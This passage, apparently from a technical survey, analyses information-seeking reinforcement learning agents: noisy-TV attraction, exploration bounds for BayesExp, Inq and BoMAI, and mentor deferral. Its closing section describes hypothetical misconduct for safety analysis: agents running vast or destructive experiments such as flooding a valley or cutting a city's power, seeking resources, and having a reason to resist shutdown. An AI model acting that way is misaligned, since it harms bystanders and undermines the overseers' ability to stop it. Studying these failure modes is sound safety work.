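Noise can also lead an entropy-seeking agent to prefer a worse instrument. Suppose an agent must choose between two devices for reading one fair switch, then use its choice ten times. One device is always right, and the other is wrong 11 percent of the time. The entropy-seeking agent values ten exact readings at 1 bit, since nine of them only repeat the first. It values ten faulty readings at about 6 bits, of which 5 are noise and just under 1 is information, so it picks the faulty device. An information-seeking agent picks the exact device because it provides slightly more information.

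The information-seeking agent turns to the original screen only when it has nothing left to learn and its tie-breaking rule selects the screen.

### Agents in a grid world

The 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues that introduced KL-KSA also tested the agent in various toy experiments, where it behaved as they expected. According to Viteri and colleagues, the same paper showed that noise attracts both the entropy-seeking agent and a version of Square-KSA that scores whole histories.

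Aslanides tested all three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. Each run lasted 200 steps, and he averaged the results over 50 runs per agent. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, sampling 600 possible futures for each decision. He scored them by the percentage of reachable tiles they visited.

In one experiment, a noisy tile sat next to the agent's starting position. It produced random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything else the agent expected to find in the maze. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and watched the tile for the rest of the run, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

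A second experiment had no tile designed as a trap. The only randomness came from a dispenser, a tile that pays out a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. Aslanides gave the agents two classes of environments. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about the location of the single dispenser. In the second, it has a separate belief about each tile, which may be empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. The table gives the average percentage of tiles visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

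| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Separate belief about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the first class, no agent has anything left to learn once it has located the dispenser. The entropy-seeking agents then stay on the dispenser, because it is the only remaining source of randomness. No action has any value for KL-KSA at that point, so it walks at random and reaches some new tiles by accident. Aslanides attributes at least part of KL-KSA's lead of 11 percentage points to this random walk. The lead is also only a little over twice its standard error, so this column is weak evidence that KL-KSA explores better on purpose.

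The second column is stronger evidence because finding the dispenser gives the agent no information about the other tiles. After visiting an empty tile v times, the agent assigns a probability of (v + 1)/(v + 2) to that tile being empty, so some uncertainty always remains. KL-KSA had a reason to keep exploring, and it visited over 90 percent of the maze within 100 steps.

The planner probably explains part of Shannon-KSA's low score. The sampling method needs an upper limit on the score of a single step, but −log₂ ξ(e) has none, so the programmer has to choose a limit, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* calls this choice arbitrary. According to Aslanides, a limit that is too low makes the agent chase less and less probable observations, and one that is too high makes it plan poorly. An exact entropy-seeking agent would not chase them, because an observation with a probability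 of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits when it occurs but adds only 0.066 bits to the expected value. Square-KSA, whose scores are bounded, visited 14 percentage points more of the maze than Shannon-KSA.

In this maze the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. Both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than the Bayesian reward-seeking agent, although in theory the latter should do at least as well as any agent with the same beliefs. This result remains unexplained. Aslanides increased the reward-seeking agent's planning budget to 2,000 sampled futures and got a similar result. He considered a planner quirk and a software bug, but thought both unlikely. An undiscovered fault could also affect the exploration scores, but it would hardly explain the agents' behavior at the noisy tile, which was exactly what their value functions imply.

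### Surprise in the alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues also give a proof that avoids these doubts about planners. It returns to the alarm environment, where inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the random display, and playing keeps the display on. If an agent scores each observation by −log₂ of its forecast probability, then at every discount factor between 0 and 1 its optimal policy is to skip inspection, and any policy that inspects with nonzero probability is suboptimal. The same holds for Square-KSA's score for single observations.

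The proof compares the two modes step by step. At startup the agent sees one of four equally likely labels in either mode, so both choices score 2 bits, even though 1 of those bits is the answer about the alarm if the agent inspects and both are noise if it plays. At each later display step, playing scores 1 bit for a random color, and inspecting scores nothing because the display is dark.

Play also scores at least as much as inspection at every alarm check. The first check scores an average of 0.5 bits after inspection and 0.811 bits after play, because an agent that skipped inspection knows less and finds the result more surprising on average. Play therefore scores at least as much at every step and more at every display step, so its discounted total is higher for any discount factor.

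With a discount factor of 0.9, the entropy-seeking agent's totals are 2.68 bits for inspection and 8.01 bits for play. At 0.99, they are about 3 and 54 bits. More patience strengthens the preference for play because a patient agent counts more of the display's endless noise. An agent that maximizes information gain inspects at both discount factors.

Rewards for novelty can fail in the same way. Viteri and colleagues examine a bonus that pays 1/√(n + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen n times. An inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros, while a playing agent keeps seeing several different labels. If the agent sums the bonus over at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the total skips inspection.

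Another of their examples rewards randomness in both the agent's choices and the results of those choices. One action reads an unknown bit, and the other leads to one of two states at random. A policy that reads the bit with probability p scores the entropy of its choice plus 1 − p bits for the random result. This total is highest at p = 1/3, so the best policy fails to learn the bit two times out of three. All these results concern exact maximizers, and a trained system that only approximates one of these rewards might behave differently.

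### When every flip counts as a fact

The information-seeking agent ignores the screen because every environment in its class gives each flip a probability of 1/2. Deterministic environments cannot do this, because each one fixes the result of every flip in advance. In a class containing only deterministic environments, the noise term in the split is therefore zero, so the two agents coincide, as Leike notes, and the information-seeking agent is as attracted to the screen as the other agent.

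Suppose the screen shows 1,000 flips and then goes blank, and the class contains one environment for every combination of three fair switch settings and 1,000 flips. The prior entropy is 1,003 bits. Each flip now yields 1 bit of information about the environment, as much as a fair switch. If one switch were instead 90 percent likely to be up, reading it would yield less than 1 bit, so the agent would leave it unread until after the last flip. The total information is still bounded, but most of it is now about the coin flips.

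Using such a class isn't necessarily a mistake. The way a coin leaves the hand may determine how it lands, so a class that describes every throw in full detail may contain a true description.

The agent can expect to gain information from the flips even if it thinks they are probably random. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to a random screen and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over all possible sequences of 1,000 flips. The mixture still gives heads a probability of 1/2. The divergence from this forecast is zero for the random screen and 1 bit for each fixed sequence, so the expected information gain is 0.01 bits per flip. Watching never settles whether the flips are random, because the fixed sequences together give the same forecasts as the random screen.

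This matters little while there are switches to read, since the screen's expected 0.01 bits per step is far less than the 1 bit from a switch. After the third reading, the screen is the only source of information left, so the agent watches it for the rest of the 1,000 steps. It expects to gain about 10 bits in total from the screen, more than three times what it learned from the switches. This agent drifts toward noise late in life even though it maximizes expected information gain and calculates correctly.

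The class of all computable environments also contains worlds with fixed sequences of flips. Their combined weight may be far below 0.01, which makes each flip worth correspondingly less. But an agent with very little left to learn elsewhere will still prefer a millionth of a bit from the screen to a billionth of a bit from something else.

### A coin outside the class

An information-seeking agent can also keep observing noise if its hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6. The coin is actually fair.

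Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the odds are even, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin's bias, and it expects to gain 0.029 bits from the next flip. This gain is the 1 bit of uncertainty in its forecast of the flip minus the 0.971 bits of noise in a coin with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6.

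Over 10,000 flips, the agent is at even odds about 80 times on average, counting the start. The gains it expects from each flip, calculated just before that flip, add up to about 22 bits on average. Over a million flips, they add up to about 228 bits. Yet the prior entropy is only 1 bit, and the agent never expects to gain more than 1 bit in the rest of its life. Its expectations are consistent with each other, but they depend on a mixture that does not match the coin.

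The agent's attraction to the coin weakens as the lead of heads or tails grows, and recovers as it shrinks. The lead follows a random walk that is certain to return to zero, but the average time it takes is infinite. When heads lead by 30, the agent considers 0.6 about 190,000 times as likely as 0.4 and expects less than a millionth of a bit from another flip. It would then leave for almost any other source of information, nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

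The case also depends on a tie, since the fair coin is equally far from both hypotheses. If the true probability of heads were 0.55, the beliefs would settle on 0.6, the closer hypothesis, and the expected gains would approach zero. With a near-tie, the beliefs can still take a long time to settle. If the true probability is 0.51, the steady drift toward 0.6 takes about 2,500 flips to become as large as the random swings.

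The designer can remove the attraction by adding the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair. With three equally likely hypotheses, in which the probability of heads is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the prior entropy is 1.585 bits and the fair coin has a prior weight of 1/3. Because the true environment is now in the class, the bound applies, and the agent's expected information gains add up to at most 1.585 × 3 = 4.75 bits on average, however often it tosses the coin.

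### Learned approximations and the noisy TV

Practical systems rarely have an explicit list of environments with exact weights. They use a learned model, usually a neural network, and reward the agent for a quantity the model computes. Choosing this quantity is a long-standing problem. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) described two poor choices. An agent rewarded for data it can compress easily would stay in the dark, where nothing changes, while one rewarded for data it cannot compress would sit in front of a screen of white noise. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in compression instead.

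Deep learning researchers later encountered the second problem, which they call the "noisy TV" problem. Many of their systems add an exploration bonus to the ordinary reward, and this bonus is often the model's prediction error. If the three-switch world's screen shows heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 at every step. Training cannot reduce the error below this, so the bonus never fades. A switch earns a bonus only until the model has learned its position.

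Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a bonus persists, the agent keeps returning to places it already understands. Its final behavior may also be wrong for the task, because the bonus has permanently changed what the agent maximizes. They therefore study bonuses based on information gain about the parameters of the agent's model. Houthooft and colleagues used such a bonus in 2016, computing it one step ahead with a neural network, but did not prove that it would fade.

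Caron and colleagues prove that these bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its world works and what that world rewards. Their setting is narrower than Leike's. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent starts with a prior over the unknown parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the true parameters are among those it considers. The fair coin violates this last condition when the agent considers only probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent never becomes certain about it.

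Caron and colleagues also divide uncertainty differently from the split into information and noise. They start from the entropy of the parameters, subtract the information gain from an observation, and call the remainder noise that no data can reduce. In the three-switch world, this would classify 2 of the 3 bits as noise after one reading, although the agent can remove them by reading the other two switches. The noise in an observation is the unpredictability that remains when the parameters are known. The difference doesn't affect the bonus, because the information term is the same in both divisions.

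A bonus can measure information gain and still reward the wrong kind of learning. Caron and colleagues cite a result that count-based bonuses can be interpreted as information gain for an agent with a statistical model of its observations. Yet in the alarm environment, a bonus of this type leads the agent to skip inspection. The two results are compatible because the bonus tracks a model of how often each label appears, whereas inspection reveals a fact about the alarm.

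For large problems, Caron and colleagues have to approximate the posterior. One of their methods trains a group of neural networks, called an ensemble, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They report that their planning method, which uses such approximations, substantially outperformed the alternatives in tasks with rare rewards or with exploration as the only goal. In a simple world, even a crude approximation can be good enough. In the second column of the grid-world results, KL-KSA used a substitute for its exact entropy, based on each tile's probability of being a dispenser, and still visited nearly every tile.

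Late in life, however, even a small error in the approximation may exceed the real gains. Suppose a large ensemble learns the screen's probability of heads. The system stores only the last 100 flips, and each network trains on its own random sample of them. The networks' estimates typically differ from 0.5 by about 5 percentage points. If the agent treats the networks as rival hypotheses, it computes an expected gain of about 0.007 bits from the next flip, although it would learn nothing from it. This figure never falls, because the system keeps discarding old flips. An agent that maximizes it will read the switches first, but it will choose the screen over any source that offers less than 0.007 bits of real information. With enough storage for 10,000 flips, the error would shrink to about 0.00007 bits.

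## Agents in which information gain is one motive among others

A pure information-seeking agent compares information gains only with each other, so it pursues them however small they become. An agent that also seeks reward compares them with rewards, which need not shrink, so late in its life it explores less and acts mainly for reward.

Suppose an agent can either toss the doubtful coin, which is fair or two-headed, or pull a lever that always gives 0.01 units of reward. The agent looks one step ahead and values one bit of information as much as one unit of reward. The first toss is worth 0.311, so the agent starts with the coin. After nine heads in a row, another toss is worth 0.009, which is less than the lever gives, and the agent switches. Pulling the lever reveals nothing about the coin, so the value of a toss stays at 0.009 and the agent never returns to the coin, leaving 0.02 bits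 of uncertainty unresolved.

A fixed exchange rate between information and reward can make an agent stop exploring while it still has something to learn. A designer can avoid this by gradually lowering the information gain required to explore, or by letting the agent explore at random with a probability that depends on the gain.

### Exploring in bursts

Reward alone gives an agent some reason to explore, but that reason can disappear early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always yields a reward of 0.5. The second yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that step never comes.

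Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, and never trying it is worth 0.5, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Any later attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so an agent that maximizes expected reward never tries again and may miss a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of its life.

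Long after step 100, the probability that the second action has started to give reward is close to 1/103, so trying it again has an expected information gain of about 0.079 bits. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, responds to gains like this one, and Leike and Hutter's alternating agent approximates it. If more than a threshold of εₜ bits is available within its effective horizon at step t, BayesExp follows the best information-seeking policy for that entire horizon. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward for one step and checks again. With a threshold of 1/√t bits, BayesExp returns to the second action within a few hundred steps.

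*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* requires a threshold εₜ for which the length of a burst, divided by t × εₜ, shrinks to zero as t grows. This limits the share of its life that the agent expects to spend exploring. The agent expects each burst that starts by step t to yield more than εₜ bits on average, so with a prior entropy of 20 bits it expects fewer than 20/εₜ such bursts. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 1/√t, a burst at step one trillion lasts 1,375 steps. The agent can then expect at most 20 million bursts, which take up less than 3 percent of its life. At step one million, the same calculation allows 13.8 million exploratory steps, which is more than the agent has taken in total, so the bound has no effect.

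Between bursts of exploration, little information is available under any policy, so the agent's forecasts are nearly right for every policy and it earns close to the best possible reward. During a burst it may earn nothing. BayesExp is therefore only weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero when averaged over its life. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to go to zero. On a slot machine with a good arm and a bad one, a weakly optimal agent pulls the good arm in a fraction of steps that approaches 1, while a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling it at each step approaches 1.

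Even the weak guarantee depends on the discounting. No agent can achieve it if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

The 2019 agent of Cohen and colleagues, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, explores at random. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, where an m-step expedition is the plan that maximizes expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq follows a given expedition with probability

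ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × V },

where V is the information the agent expected to gain from the whole expedition when it began, and η is an exploration constant that the designer chooses. If Inq draws no expedition, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The first term in the formula limits ρ to 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for a two-step one and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. At any time, Inq can choose from up to m expeditions of length m, because it can start a new one or continue one that began up to m − 1 steps ago. Expeditions of length m therefore have a combined probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

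Inq never commits to an expedition. It completes an m-step expedition only if it chooses the right action at every step, so the probability of completing a two-step expedition can be as low as 1/144. This avoids the repeated periods of low reward that an agent would have if it had to finish every long expedition, though it seems inefficient. An expedition keeps the probability it had at the start, so Inq may briefly follow an old plan after the information is gone.

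Finite entropy forces this exploration to die out. If Inq follows an m-step expedition with probability ρ, the rule implies that V is at least ρ/η. Inq completes the expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, so over the next m steps it really does expect to gain at least ρᵐ × ρ/η. Adding up these gains over consecutive blocks of m steps gives at most the prior entropy. There are m ways to divide time into such blocks, depending on where the first one starts, which contributes a factor of m. Moving from the agent's forecast to the true environment μ divides the limit by w(μ), as before:

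E_μ[ Σ ρᵐ⁺¹ ] ≤ m × η × Ent(w) / w(μ).

The sum over all steps is finite, so ρ goes to zero with probability 1 for each length m. Expeditions of M or more steps have a combined probability of at most 1/M, however much information they are expected to yield, so the total exploration probability also goes to zero.

From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Once the expected information gain of the best expedition of a given length is close to zero, so is that of every other plan of that length, and Inq's predictions for all of them are nearly correct. Randomness is essential, because earlier work had shown that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. A random policy can explore infinitely often even as its exploration probability approaches zero, for example by exploring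 with probability 1/t at step t.

The theorem assumes a bounded horizon, meaning that the effective horizon never exceeds some fixed length. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Inq's forecasts for the next 100 steps eventually become accurate, as do its forecasts for the next 1,000, though those may take longer. If the horizon grew with age, it might always extend beyond the steps Inq can forecast accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

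No computable policy has this property for all computable environments, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in grid worlds. They kept the dispenser, discount factor, six-step planner and number of runs from Aslanides's maze experiments, added a 20-by-20 grid to the 10-by-10 one, and set the exploration constant to 1. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, an agent that draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

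On the small grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On the large grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the short planning horizon. When the Thompson agent draws a world in which the dispenser is more than six steps away, it moves at random, while the other two always have a reason to visit unexplored tiles. The result shows that the exploration rule is usable but is only weak evidence for the theorem, because good exploration in a grid world means visiting new tiles and the planner never considers expeditions longer than six steps.

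### Handing control to a mentor

An agent can also learn by watching someone else act. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent called BoMAI that lives in episodes of fixed length. Before each episode, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if a human mentor chose all the actions. It then hands the episode to the mentor with probability

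p = min{ 1, η × expected gain }.

The information gain is about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and BoMAI has a prior with finite entropy over each. In each episode it controls, BoMAI maximizes that episode's expected reward under the most probable environment.

The limited-exploration theorem for BoMAI bounds the squares of these probabilities. The agent hands over an episode with probability p and then expects to gain at least p/η, so the episode's expected gain is at least p²/η. Adding up all episodes gives

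E[ Σ p² ] ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(μ) × w(πʰ)),

where πʰ is the mentor's policy and Ent(w) is the combined entropy of both priors. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as meaning, in essence, that the expected value of p falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the number of the episode. Scattered episodes can still have a high probability.

The theorem also doesn't limit the total number of requests; it only requires the mentor's share of episodes to go to zero. If p were i^(−0.6), for example, the squares would add up to only 5.6, but the expected number of mentor episodes would be about 626 in the first million and would keep growing without limit.

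BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, up to an error that goes to zero. It may earn more, since it can combine what it learned from the mentor in ways the mentor never tried.

The 2020 paper extends the idea to Mentee, an agent without episodes. Mentee uses Inq's weights for different lengths, but the mentor chooses the action at each exploratory step. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that, with a bounded horizon, its value approaches or exceeds the mentor's. They use a mentor because exploring enough for asymptotic optimality can be fatal in a dangerous world.

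Mentee can stop deferring while much of its uncertainty remains. In the three-switch world, a mentor who only reads the first switch can teach the agent 1 bit about the world. Further mentoring would not reveal the other 2 bits. The agent learns how the other switches are set only if pursuing reward happens to lead it to them.

The experiment with Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid in which each tile had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred on 6.7 percent of its steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points. The comparison gave Mentee an advantage, because the other agents could learn where a trap was only by falling into it.

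### How long exploration can last

The theorems guarantee that exploration fades but say very little about when. Take Inq's one-step expeditions, with an exploration constant of 1, a prior entropy of 20 nats (about 29 bits) and a true world with a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰. This weight is unremarkable for such a prior, because identifying the world takes 30 bits, close to the average. For m = 1, the bound on the sum of ρ² is

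1 × 1 × 20 × 2³⁰ ≈ 21 billion.

A step at which Inq explores with probability 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum. The theorem therefore allows about 2.1 trillion steps with an exploration probability of at least 0.1. At one step per second, these steps would take 68,000 years. For two-step expeditions, the bound applies to the sum of ρ³ and is twice as large, so it allows about 340 trillion steps with a probability of at least 0.05.

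This is only an upper bound. The same argument applied to the agent's own forecast, which leaves out the division by w(μ), gives a limit of only 2,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.1. The factor of 2³⁰ accounts for the possibility that the true world is one of the few in which the agent explores far more than it expected.

In the three-switch world, the prior entropy is 2.08 nats and every world has a weight of 1/8, so the theorem allows up to 1,663 steps with a probability of at least 0.1. If one-step expeditions were Inq's only way to read a switch, it would read a new one with probability 1/2 at each step and finish after an average of only six steps.

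BoMAI's bound is just as loose. If the combined weight of the true environment and the mentor's policy is 2⁻³⁰, and the other numbers stay the same, the theorem guarantees that the mentor's expected share of episodes is below 10 percent only after about 2.1 trillion episodes. (This uses the fact that the average of n numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares.)

A designer can lower all these ceilings by choosing a smaller η, but the agent then explores less at every level of uncertainty and takes longer to learn.

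### Information falls faster than error

If an agent stops exploring once the expected gain is low, its reward depends on how wrong it can still be when it stops. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) study this in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, for worlds with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores its options by the reward and the information it expects from them, weighting the two in a fixed ratio.

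After N trials of an action in a given state, the information expected from the next trial falls as 1/N. The error in the agent's estimate of what the action leads to, measured in future reward, falls only as 1/√N. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, when the outcomes vary enough, the probability that the estimate is too low by an amount of order 1/√N does not go to zero as N grows. The agent loses reward only if this underestimate leads it to a worse choice.

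A coin with an unknown bias close to 1/2 shows the two rates:

| Tosses | Expected gain from the next toss | Typical error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 nats | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 nats | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 nats | 0.0005 |

The difference can make an agent give up its best action. Suppose one action tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 and gives a reward of 1 for each head, while a second action always gives 0.5. The agent starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, looks one step ahead and values a nat of information at half a unit of reward. After 25 tosses with 12 heads, it estimates the probability of heads at 13/27, or 0.481. The next toss would provide 0.018 nats, worth 0.009, so the agent values the toss at 0.490 and switches to the second action. That action reveals nothing about the coin, so the agent's estimate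 stays the same and it never returns to tossing.

With these numbers, the agent quits the first time tails outnumber heads. For this coin, that eventually happens with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent, and the agent then loses an average of 0.05 per step forever. An agent that seeks only information would keep tossing, because the sure payment offers none.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen for any fixed exchange rate. They construct a world with four states, two actions and two steps per episode. In this world, a reward-maximizing agent with an information bonus has a probability of at least 1/24 of ceasing to choose the best action, however many episodes follow. Valuing information more highly postpones the problem without removing it, and the number of times the agent tries the best action before stopping grows at most in proportion to the square of the exchange rate,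 once the rate is large.

They fix this by basing the bonus on the square root of the information gain, which falls at the same rate as the error. In the coin example, half the square root of 0.018 is 0.067, so the coin scores 0.548 and the agent keeps tossing. The bonus also needs a factor that grows slowly with the number of episodes and a scale that matches the range of possible rewards, so that the agent is unlikely ever to abandon the best action. Total regret over T steps then grows only as √T. For a fixed reward function, this guarantee is no better than the one Kandemir and Çelikok obtain for agents that only count their trials. But the information bonus has an advantage over bonuses tailored to one reward function when someone chooses new rewards after seeing the agent's data.

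BayesExp and Inq avoid permanent abandonment in a different way. While the agent ignores the coin, the expected gain from a toss stays at 0.018 nats, or 0.026 bits. A threshold of 1/√t bits falls below this by about step 1,500, so BayesExp's rule would send the agent back to the coin. Inq's rule, with an exploration constant of 1, would make it toss the coin about once every 55 steps through one-step expeditions alone. (The convergence theorems do not cover a continuous range of biases, and Cohen and colleagues leave that extension to future work.)

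In the coin example, the agent also stops exploring while there is still information to gain. Gains that fall as 1/N add up to an infinite total, but each new gain eventually becomes too small to outweigh reward. Exploration can therefore fade in an agent with two goals even if its prior entropy is infinite.

If an agent stops gathering information when the expected gain falls below a fixed threshold, the threshold determines how accurate its estimates are. An agent that stops tossing a nearly fair coin when it expects less than 0.01 nats from the next toss will have made about 50 tosses, and its estimate will typically be off by 7 percentage points. To reduce the error to 0.7 points, the designer has to lower the threshold a hundredfold, to 0.0001 nats, and the agent needs about 5,000 tosses. In a general class of environments, the squared error in a forecast probability is at most the remaining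 gain divided by the agent's weight on the true environment. The agent cannot calculate this bound because it does not know which environment is the true one.

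## What a finite supply of information means for safety

A knowledge-seeking agent that can gain only a finite amount of information may seem safe to leave running. The hopeful argument is that it will act only a finite amount, so it can do only limited harm and will eventually be harmless.

The premise that the supply of information is finite holds for an information-seeking agent whose prior has finite entropy and which adds no new hypotheses, although the agent may gain far more information in the true world than it expected. The rest of the argument does not follow from this premise.

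### Any gain justifies any experiment

A limit on information would limit an agent's activity if its objective penalized acting, but a pure information-seeking agent's objective has no such penalty. The agent is indifferent between an experiment that uses a match and one that uses a power station for a year if both yield the same number of bits. It picks the action with the highest value, however small that value is, so it will run a huge experiment for a tiny gain when nothing better is available.

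Suppose the agent has settled everything except one hypothesis, to which it gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Only a vast engineering project can test it. If the test is conclusive, its expected gain is the entropy of this last uncertainty:

2⁻²⁰ × 20 + (1 − 2⁻²⁰) × log₂ (1 / (1 − 2⁻²⁰)) ≈ 0.00002 bits.

The agent gains nothing by waiting, so it starts the project. A reward-seeking agent that stood to gain 1,000 units of reward if the hypothesis were true would give up at most about 0.001 units to find out whether it is true.

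Discounting shrinks the gain but leaves it above zero, so the decision does not change. Only a hard horizon shorter than the project would rule the project out.

A test that takes few resources doesn't replace the project either. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, its expected gain is 0.0000095 bits, less than half the project's. The agent runs this test first and almost certainly gets a negative result, which lowers the probability of the hypothesis to about one in a billion. The project is still the best action available, although its expected gain is now 0.00000003 bits.

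The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips has a bounded goal, but after making them it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check. The knowledge-seeking agent has certainty itself as its goal, whereas Bostrom's AI seeks certainty only to make sure that it has made the right number of paperclips.

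Large experiments also give the agent a reason to acquire resources. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) studies agents that seek empowerment, roughly the influence their actions have on what they later observe. Such an agent prefers a region where it has many possible actions and only partial knowledge over one where it can do and learn less. According to the paper, this often looks like power-seeking, and the same concern applies to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

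A finite supply of information limits how much extra power is worth. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and can either read one switch per step or spend 40 steps building a machine that then reads 20 switches per step. With 1,000 unread switches, the machine raises the agent's total from 100 bits to 1,000. With 50 switches, the agent can read them all without the machine, so building it adds nothing, and an agent that discounts would rather read immediately. But if the machine would add even a millionth of a bit to the total, an agent that doesn't discount builds it.

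The same reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that is shut down loses at most the information it could have gained by resolving its remaining uncertainty. But if that gives it even a tiny reason to resist, nothing in its value function counts against resisting.

### Harm in a single step

Even an agent that acts only three times and learns only 3 bits in its whole life can do great harm. Suppose the third switch in the three-switch world lies at the bottom of a reservoir, and the agent can read it only by opening the dam, which floods the valley. Reading the switch gives 1 bit and waiting gives none, so the agent opens the dam.

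The harm may also come early. An agent that discounts future gains prefers to make large gains first, and it may choose a quick, destructive method over a slow, careful one. If the most informative experiments are also the most dangerous, the agent runs them while it still has nearly all of its information left to gain.

A knowledge-seeking agent could learn some facts about people by running harmful experiments. For example, it could cut off a city's electricity for a month to learn how the city copes. Even though the agent would need to run this experiment only once, everyone in the city would have to live through the outage.

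An agent with nothing left to learn can still be harmful, because its behavior then depends on how it breaks ties between equally valued actions. If it chooses at random among 1,000 actions at each step and one of them is harmful, it has a 63 percent chance of taking the harmful one within 1,000 steps. A rule that makes it wait would prevent this, but only once the actions' values are exactly equal.

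To get a limit on harm from a limit on information, a designer would also need a limit on the harm per bit. If the agent never caused more than h units of expected harm for each bit it expected to gain, its total expected harm would be at most h times the prior entropy. A pure knowledge-seeker's objective includes no such limit.

### Charging for activity

The best repair for the hopeful argument is to give the agent an exchange rate. Suppose the designer subtracts a cost of c bits from the agent's value for every step of activity and lets it stop at any time for free. If N is the number of active steps, the value of a policy without discounting is

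V = E[total information gain] − c × E[N].

Stopping immediately is worth 0, so the best policy is worth at least 0. Its expected cost therefore can't exceed its expected gain, which is at most the prior entropy:

c × E[N] ≤ Ent(w), and therefore E[N] ≤ Ent(w) / c.

With a prior entropy of 20 bits and a cost of 0.05 bits per step, the agent expects to be active for at most 400 steps. An agent with 20 unread switches and a reader that works on 5 percent of attempts can reach this limit. Each attempt has an expected gain of 0.05 bits, exactly its cost, so the agent is indifferent between trying and stopping. With a less reliable reader, it would never start. If it tries until it has read every switch, it makes an average of 400 attempts.

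The same limit holds with geometric discounting. Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's best plan at step t, and gₜ its expected gain at that step. The value Vₜ is never negative, because stopping is free, and it never exceeds the remaining uncertainty. At each active step,

c = gₜ + γ E[Vₜ₊₁] − Vₜ ≤ gₜ + E[Vₜ₊₁] − Vₜ.

When we sum over all steps, the values cancel except for the first and the last. The last value is at most the uncertainty remaining at that point, and the information gains add up to the rest of the prior entropy. The total cost is therefore again at most Ent(w).

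Even a very small penalty per active step makes the agent abandon the vast project. If the project takes a million active steps and offers 0.00002 bits, any penalty above about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per step is enough. The agent then leaves some questions unanswered forever, as the designer intended.

This limit uses the agent's own forecast. Since N is never negative, the earlier argument for the true environment μ applies here too:

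E_μ[N] ≤ Ent(w) / (c × w(μ)).

If the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the limit rises from 400 steps to about 419 million, or 13 years at one step per second. The agent can take more active steps than it expects to. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the closed door hides a panel of 20 switches. The prior entropy is 0.28 bits, so with a penalty of 0.05 bits per active step, the agent expects to take at most 5.6 active steps. It actually expects to take 1.2, one to open the door and an average of 0.2 to read switches. If the panel is there, it takes 21.

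### What counts as activity

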